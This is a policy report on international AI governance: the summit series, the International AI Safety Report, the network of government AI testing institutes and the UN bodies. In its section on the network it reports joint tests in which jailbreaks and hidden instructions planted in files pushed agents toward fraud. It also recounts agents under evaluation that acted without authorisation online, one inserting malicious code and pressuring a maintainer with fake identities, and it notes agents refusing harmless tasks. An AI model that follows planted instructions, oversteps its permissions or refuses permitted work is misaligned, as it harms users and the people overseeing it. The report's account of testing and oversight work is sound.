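Informality also helped the first hosts move fast. Seoul followed Bletchley by less than seven months, and in that time governments and companies went from a general statement about risk to a pledge with a deadline. IAPS's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which introduces a memo led by researchers at the University of Oxford, credits these early successes to the unusual format, the regular schedule and the ability to win concrete commitments.

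The gap between summits has since grown to nearly nine months before Paris, a year before New Delhi and sixteen months before Geneva. AI companies can release several generations of models in sixteen months, so a promise made in New Delhi may be out of date by the Geneva summit.

Governments can also leave and return easily. The United States declined to sign the Paris statement and signed the New Delhi one a year later, without having to withdraw from anything or apply to rejoin. The episode would probably have been much more damaging in a treaty body. But this ease means that a government loses nothing by endorsing a declaration at one summit and ignoring it at the next.

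### What it cost

Critics of the series usually treat drift and lost promises as one complaint, but they have different remedies. Drift is a change in what the summits discuss, and a host may have good reasons for it. A host can follow up on a promise with a deadline whatever the agenda. India could have set aside an hour to ask the six missing companies where their frameworks were and spent the rest of its summit on development.

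In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify the thresholds at which AI would become severely dangerous. This was work for governments, so METR and the Midas Project could not do it for them. When France took over with five new workstreams, no one was responsible for the work on thresholds, and the Paris statement left it out.

Handovers have worked best when the previous host stayed involved. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit, where the company pledge built directly on what firms had agreed at Bletchley. India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own, and Switzerland worked closely with India on its offer to host. This resembles the G20's troika, though it isn't a written rule. It passes knowledge from one government to the next, but each government passes on what it cares about, and the Seoul deadline dated from two hosts before New Delhi.

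Even the records are kept by whichever government published them. Britain put the Seoul texts on its website, where the press release about the companies is now marked as published by a previous government. Australia keeps a copy of the leaders' declaration.

In July 2026 some of the people behind the Oxford memo published *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026). The paper acknowledges that the series has grown in scale and participation, but argues that informal structures, agendas driven by the host and an improvised secretariat still limit its long-term effect on policy. It calls for technical meetings to protect the work on advanced AI as the public event grows. Several of its contributors advise governments or lead research on AI safety, so they have a particular interest in that work.

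### How a government becomes the host

Governments volunteer to host, and the next host is announced at the preceding summit. No published rule sets an order of regions or requires a vote, so the Swiss case is the clearest illustration of the process.

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, attended the Bletchley and Paris summits and told the Paris meeting that Switzerland was interested in hosting. On 25 June 2025 the government said it intended to host the 2027 summit in Geneva (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). It confirmed the offer in January 2026 and said a final decision would come at the New Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). On 19 February the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva was ready to host.

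Parmelin also said that Switzerland looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo and Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). In May, Swiss officials told the workshop described by the Global Network Initiative that the Emirates and Japan had expressed interest in hosting future summits, so Japan may be the next host after 2028.

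Choosing hosts this way means that every host wants the job and is more willing to put effort and money into it. It also favours governments with something to promote. Switzerland said in its first announcement that the summit would reinforce its position as a centre of research and innovation. No government has yet volunteered by offering to check whether the last summit's promises were kept, which would bring it much less attention.

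### What Switzerland plans

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the city's exhibition centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: using AI to spread prosperity, and making sure that people use it safely and responsibly. These are broad enough to include almost anything from the previous four summits. Governments, businesses, researchers and civil society will be consulted beforehand at events called "Road to Geneva".

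Rösti announced the date of the Geneva summit at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Switzerland wants everyone, including developing countries, to take part in AI, and wants better links between rule-making, science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

In August the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. She coordinates the preparations and is to help shape the summit's focus and bring in senior participants. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that Rösti was confident of success despite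 this rather small budget.

Wyckoff estimated that a new international body would need $5 million to $7 million a year, so the two-day summit in Geneva will cost about as much as running a modest permanent office for a year.

Switzerland expects outside contributions to cover part of the summit's cost. The government says that sponsors will have no influence on the summit's direction, agenda or political results. That assurance will matter most if AI companies are among the sponsors, since a host may find it awkward to ask them about overdue promises.

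Swiss officials have spoken more directly than earlier hosts about what happens after the summit. The Federal Office of Communications told the workshop in May that it wanted to help establish continuity for the series' outcomes and was considering how to institutionalise the series. It also wanted to avoid duplicating the Global Dialogue and AI for Good, both of which met in Geneva in July 2026. These aims conflict slightly, because an institution needs its own purpose, and if the summits cover development, access and governance in general, the UN already has forums with far more members for those subjects.

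Checking the Seoul commitments is the clearest example of a job that would belong to the summits alone, because the UN forums did not make the commitments and have no mandate to check them. Yet neither of the Swiss announcements in August mentions promises from earlier summits. The government speaks of new "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches".

People who answered Swiss consultations have asked for more follow-up on summit commitments. ICT4Peace, a foundation based in Switzerland, gathered 52 substantive written submissions and held a round table. Its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports recurring frustration with principles that nobody carries out. The contributors volunteered their views, so they may well be more dissatisfied than most. At a workshop in May, the participants from Asia asked whether the Geneva summit would track what governments had promised in New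 Delhi. Others proposed a public register that gives every commitment an owner and a deadline, with a review between summits.

Switzerland could start such a register with little effort, since METR has already done much of the work for the Seoul frameworks. The register would pass in 2028 to the United Arab Emirates, whose Technology Innovation Institute was one of the six signatories without a framework on METR's list.

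## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, commissioned at the Bletchley summit, summarises the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what harm it could cause and how to reduce that harm. A small standing secretariat inside the British government has supported the report whichever country hosted the summit, and has helped to produce an interim report, two full editions and two shorter updates.

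### The commission and the people

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, the countries present agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. The commission, published as the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), limited the writers to summarising existing research and pointing out where more was needed, without making policy recommendations. The first report was due before the next summit. Britain, as host, chose the chair and promised to set up the secretariat.

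The report's chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio describes the UN's climate panel as the inspiration. GPAI followed the same model, but its experts and governments clashed over policy advice. The Bletchley commission settled the question of policy advice before writing began.

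Bengio appoints the writers. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had 33 writers, most from universities and research groups, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Governments nominate the members of a separate Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts and promote the findings in their own countries. According to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the panel in July 2025 included professors from Brazil and India, Canada's chief science adviser, a Sony executive nominated by Japan, France's national coordinator for AI and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department.

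The 2026 edition names fourteen people in the secretariat. Nine work at Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), which also tests advanced models, and five at Mila, a Quebec research institute that Bengio directed when the first full edition came out. Some may have other duties, but this is far more staff than any summit declaration has had.

### From draft to publication

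The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the original rules for producing the report. Together with the account of the process in the 2026 edition, they give roughly this sequence:

1. The chair decides the scope and picks the writers, with advice from the secretariat.
2. The writers draft their sections, and outside specialists review them.
3. A combined draft goes to the government nominees, a group of senior scientific advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
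4. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits.
5. The writers and the chair decide which comments to accept.
6. A near-final version goes back to the panel. Members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.
7. The chair settles the final wording.

Governments can object to a sentence in the International AI Safety Report but cannot remove it. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes the text hard for them to disown later. Yoshua Bengio's team can publish faster, but its report does not commit governments to anything.

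The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) goes too far in claiming "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first full edition. Several government officials sit on the panel that comments on drafts, and companies comment too. The 18 industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which have an interest in how the report describes their models. The rules let the chair reject their comments, which is a weaker protection than the report claims.

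British officials have some influence over the report through its secretariat, which under the 2024 rules advises Bengio on who should write it and how to make it suitable for policymakers. GPAI's secretariat had much less say over what the experts produced because it was barred from coordinating anything substantive.

### Editions and updates

| Publication | Date | Summit it preceded | Nominees on the panel |
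|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, four days later | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | Paris, in February | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | None | As above |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | None | As above |
| Second full report | February 2026 | New Delhi, the same month | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

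About 100 experts contributed to the first full report and slightly more to the second, but far fewer did the writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 92 named authors, including the panel members, who gave only technical feedback.

The secretariat timed the full reports to the summits. The 2024 rules scheduled the first for the last quarter of that year, but it appeared at the end of January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

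The two Key Updates are better evidence of a working secretariat because no summit was due when they came out. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio described the first as a bridge to the next full report, needed because AI capabilities had kept changing in the nine months since the previous report. The second covered technical safeguards and risk management. The report's secretariat therefore passes Wallace and Singer's test of working between meetings, unlike the summit series as a whole.

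The work also continued through political changes that ended other summit projects. Britain changed government in July 2024, between the interim report and the first full one, and the new ministers kept the secretariat. In February 2025 they presented the full report at the Paris summit and refused to sign the summit's statement, but they continued to fund the report.

### What later hosts did with it

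Every host since Bletchley has given the report a place at its summit. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, praised the first full edition before the Paris meeting and said the work should continue in the long term, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. In a foreword to the second edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions testing and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but also argues that for India and other developing countries, safety is closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data.

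Summit decisions that the report changed are much harder to find. The Paris statement contained no thresholds for severe risk, although the report, the most thorough review of such risks, had come out less than two weeks earlier. The New Delhi summit concentrated on development. Both hosts seem to have welcomed the report as background reading and then pursued the agendas they already had. That is consistent with the report's mandate, under which it makes no recommendations for a host to carry out.

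Researchers have used the report more directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list of research problems that scientists and officials from several countries agreed on, draws many of its proposals from the report. But some of the same people worked on both. Bengio sits on the Singapore steering committee, as do Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who are senior advisers to the report.

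National governments have also made some use of the report. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) republishes that update and lists the Australian organisations that contributed. A UK government letter about the AI Security Institute's new focus on crime and national security cited the report's 2025 edition when discussing future risks.

### One government's money

Britain commissioned the report, provides most of the named secretariat staff and owns the copyright. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, provides operational support. Neither the Bletchley commission nor the 2024 rules include a budget, so the report's cost cannot be compared with Wyckoff's estimate for a new international body.

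The International AI Safety Report started quickly because it had a single funder. The interim report came out six and a half months after it was commissioned, while GPAI took two years to get from proposal to launch. Unlike GPAI's secretariat, Bengio's has not had to ask every member government for money.

The obvious danger is that Britain loses interest. Its AI policy has already taken a "sharp turn", in the words of the full title of Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in 2025 and began joint research with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

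The report changed in a similar direction. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems and include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. The narrower scope suits an institute that works on security, but Bengio attributes it to wide consultation and to the aim of complementing the UN's new scientific panel. The report commissioned at Bletchley was also meant to have a narrow scope. British pressure is therefore possible, but the change can be explained without it.

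Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, confirmed in March 2026 that the British institute that supports the report also coordinates the international network of AI safety institutes (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The report and the network are two of the most active parts of the regime complex, and both rely on one department in London, so a British budget cut could damage both.

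If Britain withdrew, the published reports would still be available. The report has moved from the British government's website to its own, and an open licence lets anyone reuse it. The staff who find the writers, chase the reviewers and organise the panel would be harder to replace.

### Scope, representation and the American absence

The fullest outside assessment of the report, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, came early. It credited Britain with achieving a great deal in a short time but criticised the report's narrow scope, limited set of participants and short mandate. It proposed two reports, a broad one under the UN and a faster, more technical one on the risks of advanced AI, with a permanent home and more countries involved.

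Much of this has happened. The UN created its panel, and the 2026 edition left the broader subjects to it. Companies and civil society groups now review the drafts, and about thirty such groups did so in 2026. The mandate no longer has an end date, because the British government promised in January 2025 to provide the secretariat until participating countries agree on a long-term home.

The International AI Safety Report has no agreed host. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) considered three hosts for this technical report and found drawbacks in each. The network of AI safety institutes was the natural successor but had an uncertain future. The OECD had experience of similar work, but its membership was somewhat exclusive. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, was less politically contentious. The UN could also host the technical report, but running it alongside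 its own might make the technical report slower, less focused and less independent.

Some of these options now look worse. Moving the report to the network might leave the same people in charge, because Britain's institute coordinates it. Moving the report to the OECD would put it inside an organisation that China does not belong to, although China has a nominee on the report's panel, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Britain's open-ended promise also means there is no deadline for choosing. In February 2026 the secretariat was still in the AI Security Institute (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

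Representation on the panel has improved less than the report's scope. Seats are still based on Britain's guest list for the Bletchley summit, although the 2024 rules called for a review of membership after each summit. Most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration have no nominee of their own. Africa has three nominees, from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

The writers come from even fewer places. Nearly all those who wrote the 2026 edition work in Europe or North America. One works for Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, and none gives an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or India. The senior advisers and civil society reviewers come from more places, but they comment on a text others have drafted.

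The United States is the only country that was on the panel in July 2025 but missing from the second full edition in 2026. Bengio has said that the American government commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. Its absence did little harm to the science, because many of the writers work at American universities and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. It matters more politically, because the government with the most power over those developers no longer endorses the shared account of the risks. However, the United States could not stop publication by leaving, as it might have done in a body that decides by consensus.

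### Before the Geneva summit

According to the report's 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN panel's estimate that this capacity doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow five- to sixteenfold in the sixteen months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits. An edition tied to the summits would therefore be badly out of date for much of that time, though more Key Updates would help.

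Britain's January 2025 promise covers the secretariat but includes no timetable for further editions. If the secretariat keeps publishing shortly before summits, the third full report will appear in the spring or early summer of 2027.

Bengio, who chairs the report, also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, whose next annual report is meant to inform the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, a month before Geneva. Participants in a Brookings discussion noticed that both reports already cover disruption to jobs, biological risks and threats to human autonomy, despite the attempt to divide the subjects. Governments could then receive two overlapping assessments within weeks of each other, one with a British secretariat and one from the UN.

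## The network of AI safety institutes

The British institute that houses the report's secretariat also coordinates a network of ten government bodies that test AI. The G7, the OECD and the summit hosts write rules and declarations about advanced AI, but they have no laboratories. If Wyckoff's distributed secretariat has a technical arm, it should be this network.

### What an AI safety institute does

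An institute's central task is evaluation, which means giving a model tasks to find out what it can do, including whether it could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) says that the institutes also do research to improve the tests, write guidance and standards, and bring together governments, companies and scientists.

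Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. All three are technical bodies inside government that deal only with the safety of advanced AI, and none has regulatory powers. The EU's member of the network, the AI Office, is also a regulator under the AI Act. Resources also differed widely, according to figures Araujo and colleagues published in October 2024.

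| Member | Funding | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £100 million until 2030 | Testing, research, international coordination |
| United States | $10 million for 2024/25 | Testing, standards |
| Japan | Unclear | Testing, standards |
| European Union | €46.5 million to set up | Regulation, codes of practice, testing |
| Singapore | $37 million to set up in 2022 | Research |
| Canada | C$50 million | Testing |
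| France | Unclear | Research and innovation, testing |

These sums cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable. Britain's institute already had dozens of researchers, while the American one had about a dozen staff.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of AI safety institutes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists Germany and Italy among those countries. Neither was a founding member when the network first met in San Francisco that November, but Kenya was. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership was unchanged in July 2026.

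The American institute, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the network's first chair. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists three topics for the first meeting: AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The governments planned to spend their shares through their own agencies, and none of the pledges was for running the network.

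### Who runs it, and why the name changed

Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argued that the network needed a secretariat to organise meetings, align research, raise money and handle admissions, and compared three models for one. Since then, the network has not announced any staff, office or budget of its own. Its members use their own employees and publish the network's work on their own websites. Canada's site has the mission statement, NIST's has the first joint test and Singapore's has the guidance for testers.

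Britain took over the lead in December 2025, with the title of Network Coordinator instead of chair. The AI Security Institute's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes this as Britain's role "in 2026", so the network may face its next handover within weeks. No rule for choosing the next coordinator is public.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in early December 2025, when directors of the institutes met in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of testing to keep pace with AI.

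Politics very likely also played a part. Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name that February. The Trump administration then renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission towards national security, innovation and competitiveness, as Wählisch (2026) recounts in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. By December, the network's two leading members had both dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names, and a neutral name for the network probably made it easier for the United States to stay. The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presents the network as a place for the centre to advocate for American interests.

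The network's work narrowed along with its name. In 2024 the members had also agreed to build a shared approach to risk assessment, but their joint publications since the name change have been almost entirely about how to run and report tests.

### Three laboratories, one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, and their experts met weekly to compare notes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes chose widely used public question sets because they wanted to learn about joint testing, not about the model. One set contains school mathematics problems, and another tests reading comprehension, with some unanswerable questions to see whether the model invents an answer.

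| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 at first) | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first mathematics score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both tests used the same eight worked examples. The institutes shared their code, reviewed the model's answers together, and found that the two tests had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different methods to extract the final answer. Once they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one. Britain had used different worked examples, which may be why its score stayed slightly lower.

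The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. Singapore and Britain gave it basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. All three methods are valid. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, while the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get. But a rule for models scoring above 80 would have covered Llama under the American test and not under the other two. Governments that want common thresholds for dangerous AI would first have to agree on details such as how to prompt the model.

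### Ten languages

The second joint test checked whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore led it with Japan and Britain, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), which the Australian government first published on the day the Paris summit opened. All the network's members except the United States took part.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with "jailbreaks", which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules.

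Human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Both models were usually a little less safe in other languages than in English. They did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. Unexpectedly, the models did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages.

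The institutes also had a third AI model grade the answers, since human reviewers are slow and expensive. Its grades differed from the humans' on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the AI judge accepted because of the warning.

Participants from different countries caught some errors that a single laboratory working from an English list would probably have missed. For example, Canada's reviewers, who handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work as a test in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

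### Agents

In their third test, the institutes evaluated AI agents. They published the results in July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's two parts.

Singapore led the first part, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. In some tasks a user asked for something plainly criminal. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. One model behaved acceptably in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in about 23 per cent, far below the results for chat.

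These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using its tools incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The AI judges also did worse than in the chat test. One disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent.

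Britain led the second part, on cybersecurity. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two downloadable models on 119 hacking puzzles, usually with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate far more than any setting did. Rewording the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools made no significant difference.

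Some of the findings could save a small institute money. Letting an agent write more than about a million tokens hardly improved its results. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process.) Running ten attempts instead of five made the results little more certain. A single attempt is not enough, though, because on 57 per cent of the puzzles in the easier set, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

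The United States, the network's first chair, is not listed among the participants in this test either, though the institutes used software from the American centre for the hacking puzzles. It was therefore absent from two of the network's three joint tests, and Singapore and Britain kept the work going. This is a small example of what Wyckoff had in mind, because the project could continue without the country in the chair as long as other governments were willing to pay their own staff to do the work.

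### The guidance of July 2026

In February 2026 the members published a short list of lessons they agreed on, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and making the test repeatable. The first full guidance followed in July, when the network met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers tests that use existing questions and that software or another AI model grades. The main steps are:

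1. Decide why the test is needed and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose questions that measure this, are neither too easy nor too hard, and are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.
3. Set aside 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the final score, and use the others to refine the prompts and settings.
4. Record the model's version, its provider, the prompts and all the settings, and keep complete logs.
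5. Check a sample of the AI judge's grades against human ones.
6. Read the model's answers for signs of cheating, misunderstood instructions or awareness that it is being tested.

The third step stops evaluators from adjusting their prompts until the model does well on the questions they report. But it can leave few questions for the final score, perhaps 50 from a set of 200. If a model got half of those right, its score would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, larger than any of the gaps between laboratories in 2024. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and advises evaluators to work out how many questions they need.

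The guidance mainly helps members make better use of other people's tests. In 2024 three institutes had to debug their code together to find out why their scores differed. Two laboratories that follow the guidance will each have the settings and logs the other needs to repeat a test or trace a difference in scores. A government with few experts of its own can also give the document to a contractor. Australia has published it for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses (*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026).

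The guidance gives members no new legal powers and no right to see a company's models or another institute's results. *Safer together* expressed the hope that members would recognise one another's evaluations, so that a company would not have to repeat a test in several countries. The guidance does not require such recognition, but could make it easier later.

Much of the advice builds on a draft that NIST kept open for public comment until the end of March 2026. The United States therefore also benefits from the network, since nine other members have now endorsed guidance based largely on an American text.

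The guidance's biggest weakness is that it omits the tests that bear most directly on severe risks: tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether AI helps people to do harm. It also does not explain how to interpret results. The members had tested agents together a year earlier, but guidance on agents is still to come. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the next documents.

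Mistakes in testing can also do the most damage when the systems being tested are agents. In July 2026, agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Wählisch recounts that one tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The institute had given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them. It disclosed the incident and set out to change its methods, but other institutes could make the same mistake until they have common rules for such tests.

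### Do the other bodies use its work?

There appears to be no public example of the G7, the OECD, a summit host or the UN basing a decision on the network's test results. The closest example is the G7 digital ministers' promise in May 2026 to discuss comparable risk assessments with the network, but they agreed only to talk about methods.

The network has taken more ideas from the OECD, the G7 and the summits than it has given them. Its members' 2024 shared approach to risk assessment, for example, drew on earlier work by all three. *Safer together* suggested that the network could help monitor companies' compliance with the G7's code of conduct. This would fill a gap, because the OECD does not verify the companies' reports, but nobody has given the network that job.

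The summits have given the network deadlines and a place to meet more than they have commissioned work from it. The members timed the second joint test for the Paris summit. Neither the joint tests nor the guidance sets any of the severe-risk thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul, although a group of government laboratories was the obvious choice to do the technical work on them.

The results are also hard for ministers to use, because a minister who reads that "Model B" failed most of its tasks cannot tell which company made it. The members designed the tests to improve their methods, so they did not reveal which model got which score in the second test and did not name the models at all in the third.

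The EU is the most likely route from the network's work to binding rules. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act requires companies' model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the network's guidance covers both. The AI Office could use that guidance to judge whether a company's evaluations are good enough, but it doesn't have to.

### Access and secrecy

Most institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way but has no legal power to demand access. They warn that this way of working is under threat. Wählisch adds that an institute may lose its access if it criticises a company too harshly. Companies can also mention government testing in their own reports without revealing what the testers found.

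The problem is worse for a network, because a company that trusts one government with an unreleased model may not want to share it with ten. Anyone could download nearly all the models in the joint tests. That was sensible for comparing methods, but it means the network has not yet published a joint pre-release test of a leading developer's newest model.

Secrecy also limits what the members can tell one another. In the Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues for openness. But the network's summary of its advice makes an exception for details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards, which are the findings another government would most want to see.

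Two governments can share such material more easily than ten. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which they will exchange information on the risks of advanced AI and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Both already belong to the network, so they evidently think some of this work is better done between two countries.

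### China outside, Germany on its way in

China is not a member of the international network. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in a separate group, the Chinese AI Safety Network, and could not tell whether it did any work of its own. The international network can still study Chinese models, because developers release many of them for download. The AI Security Institute recently tested two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the network can test these models only after they are public, when nobody can recall them. The United States and China now have another way to discuss such risks, because they began a dialogue on AI in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*).

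Germany may become the next member. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to found an institute, after a public debate about whether criminals could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to attack German banks. The institute will analyse the most advanced models and work with other countries towards common standards. Germany signed the Seoul statement in 2024, but so far only the EU has represented it in the network.

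By September the government had not chosen a site, and Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were competing to host the institute. The government also had to decide what the institute is for. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to research threats to national security and stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics, employment and healthcare too. Bitkom's version would fit the network's present work much better.

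Wählisch thinks the more important decision is which German authority can make a company act when the institute finds a serious danger. The network cannot settle that for Germany, because neither it nor most of its members can compel companies to act.

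## The United Nations panel and dialogue

China and most developing countries are outside the G7, the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes, but every government has a seat at the United Nations. Since 2025 the UN has had two bodies that deal only with AI: a panel of scientists and a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society. Unlike the G7 and the summit series, both have permanent staff, provided by the UN, but neither has a guaranteed budget.

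### From the Global Digital Compact to the resolution

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a temporary group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report in 2024 proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue open to all countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Governments took up both ideas that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation attached to the broader Pact for the Future.

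Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details, which took another eleven months. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), by consensus.

Under the resolution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Each year they must publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they can add shorter briefs on particular subjects.

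The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lasts up to two days a year. It alternates between Geneva and New York and takes place alongside an existing UN conference. The President of the General Assembly, who also changes every year, appoints two new co-chairs for each session. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI.

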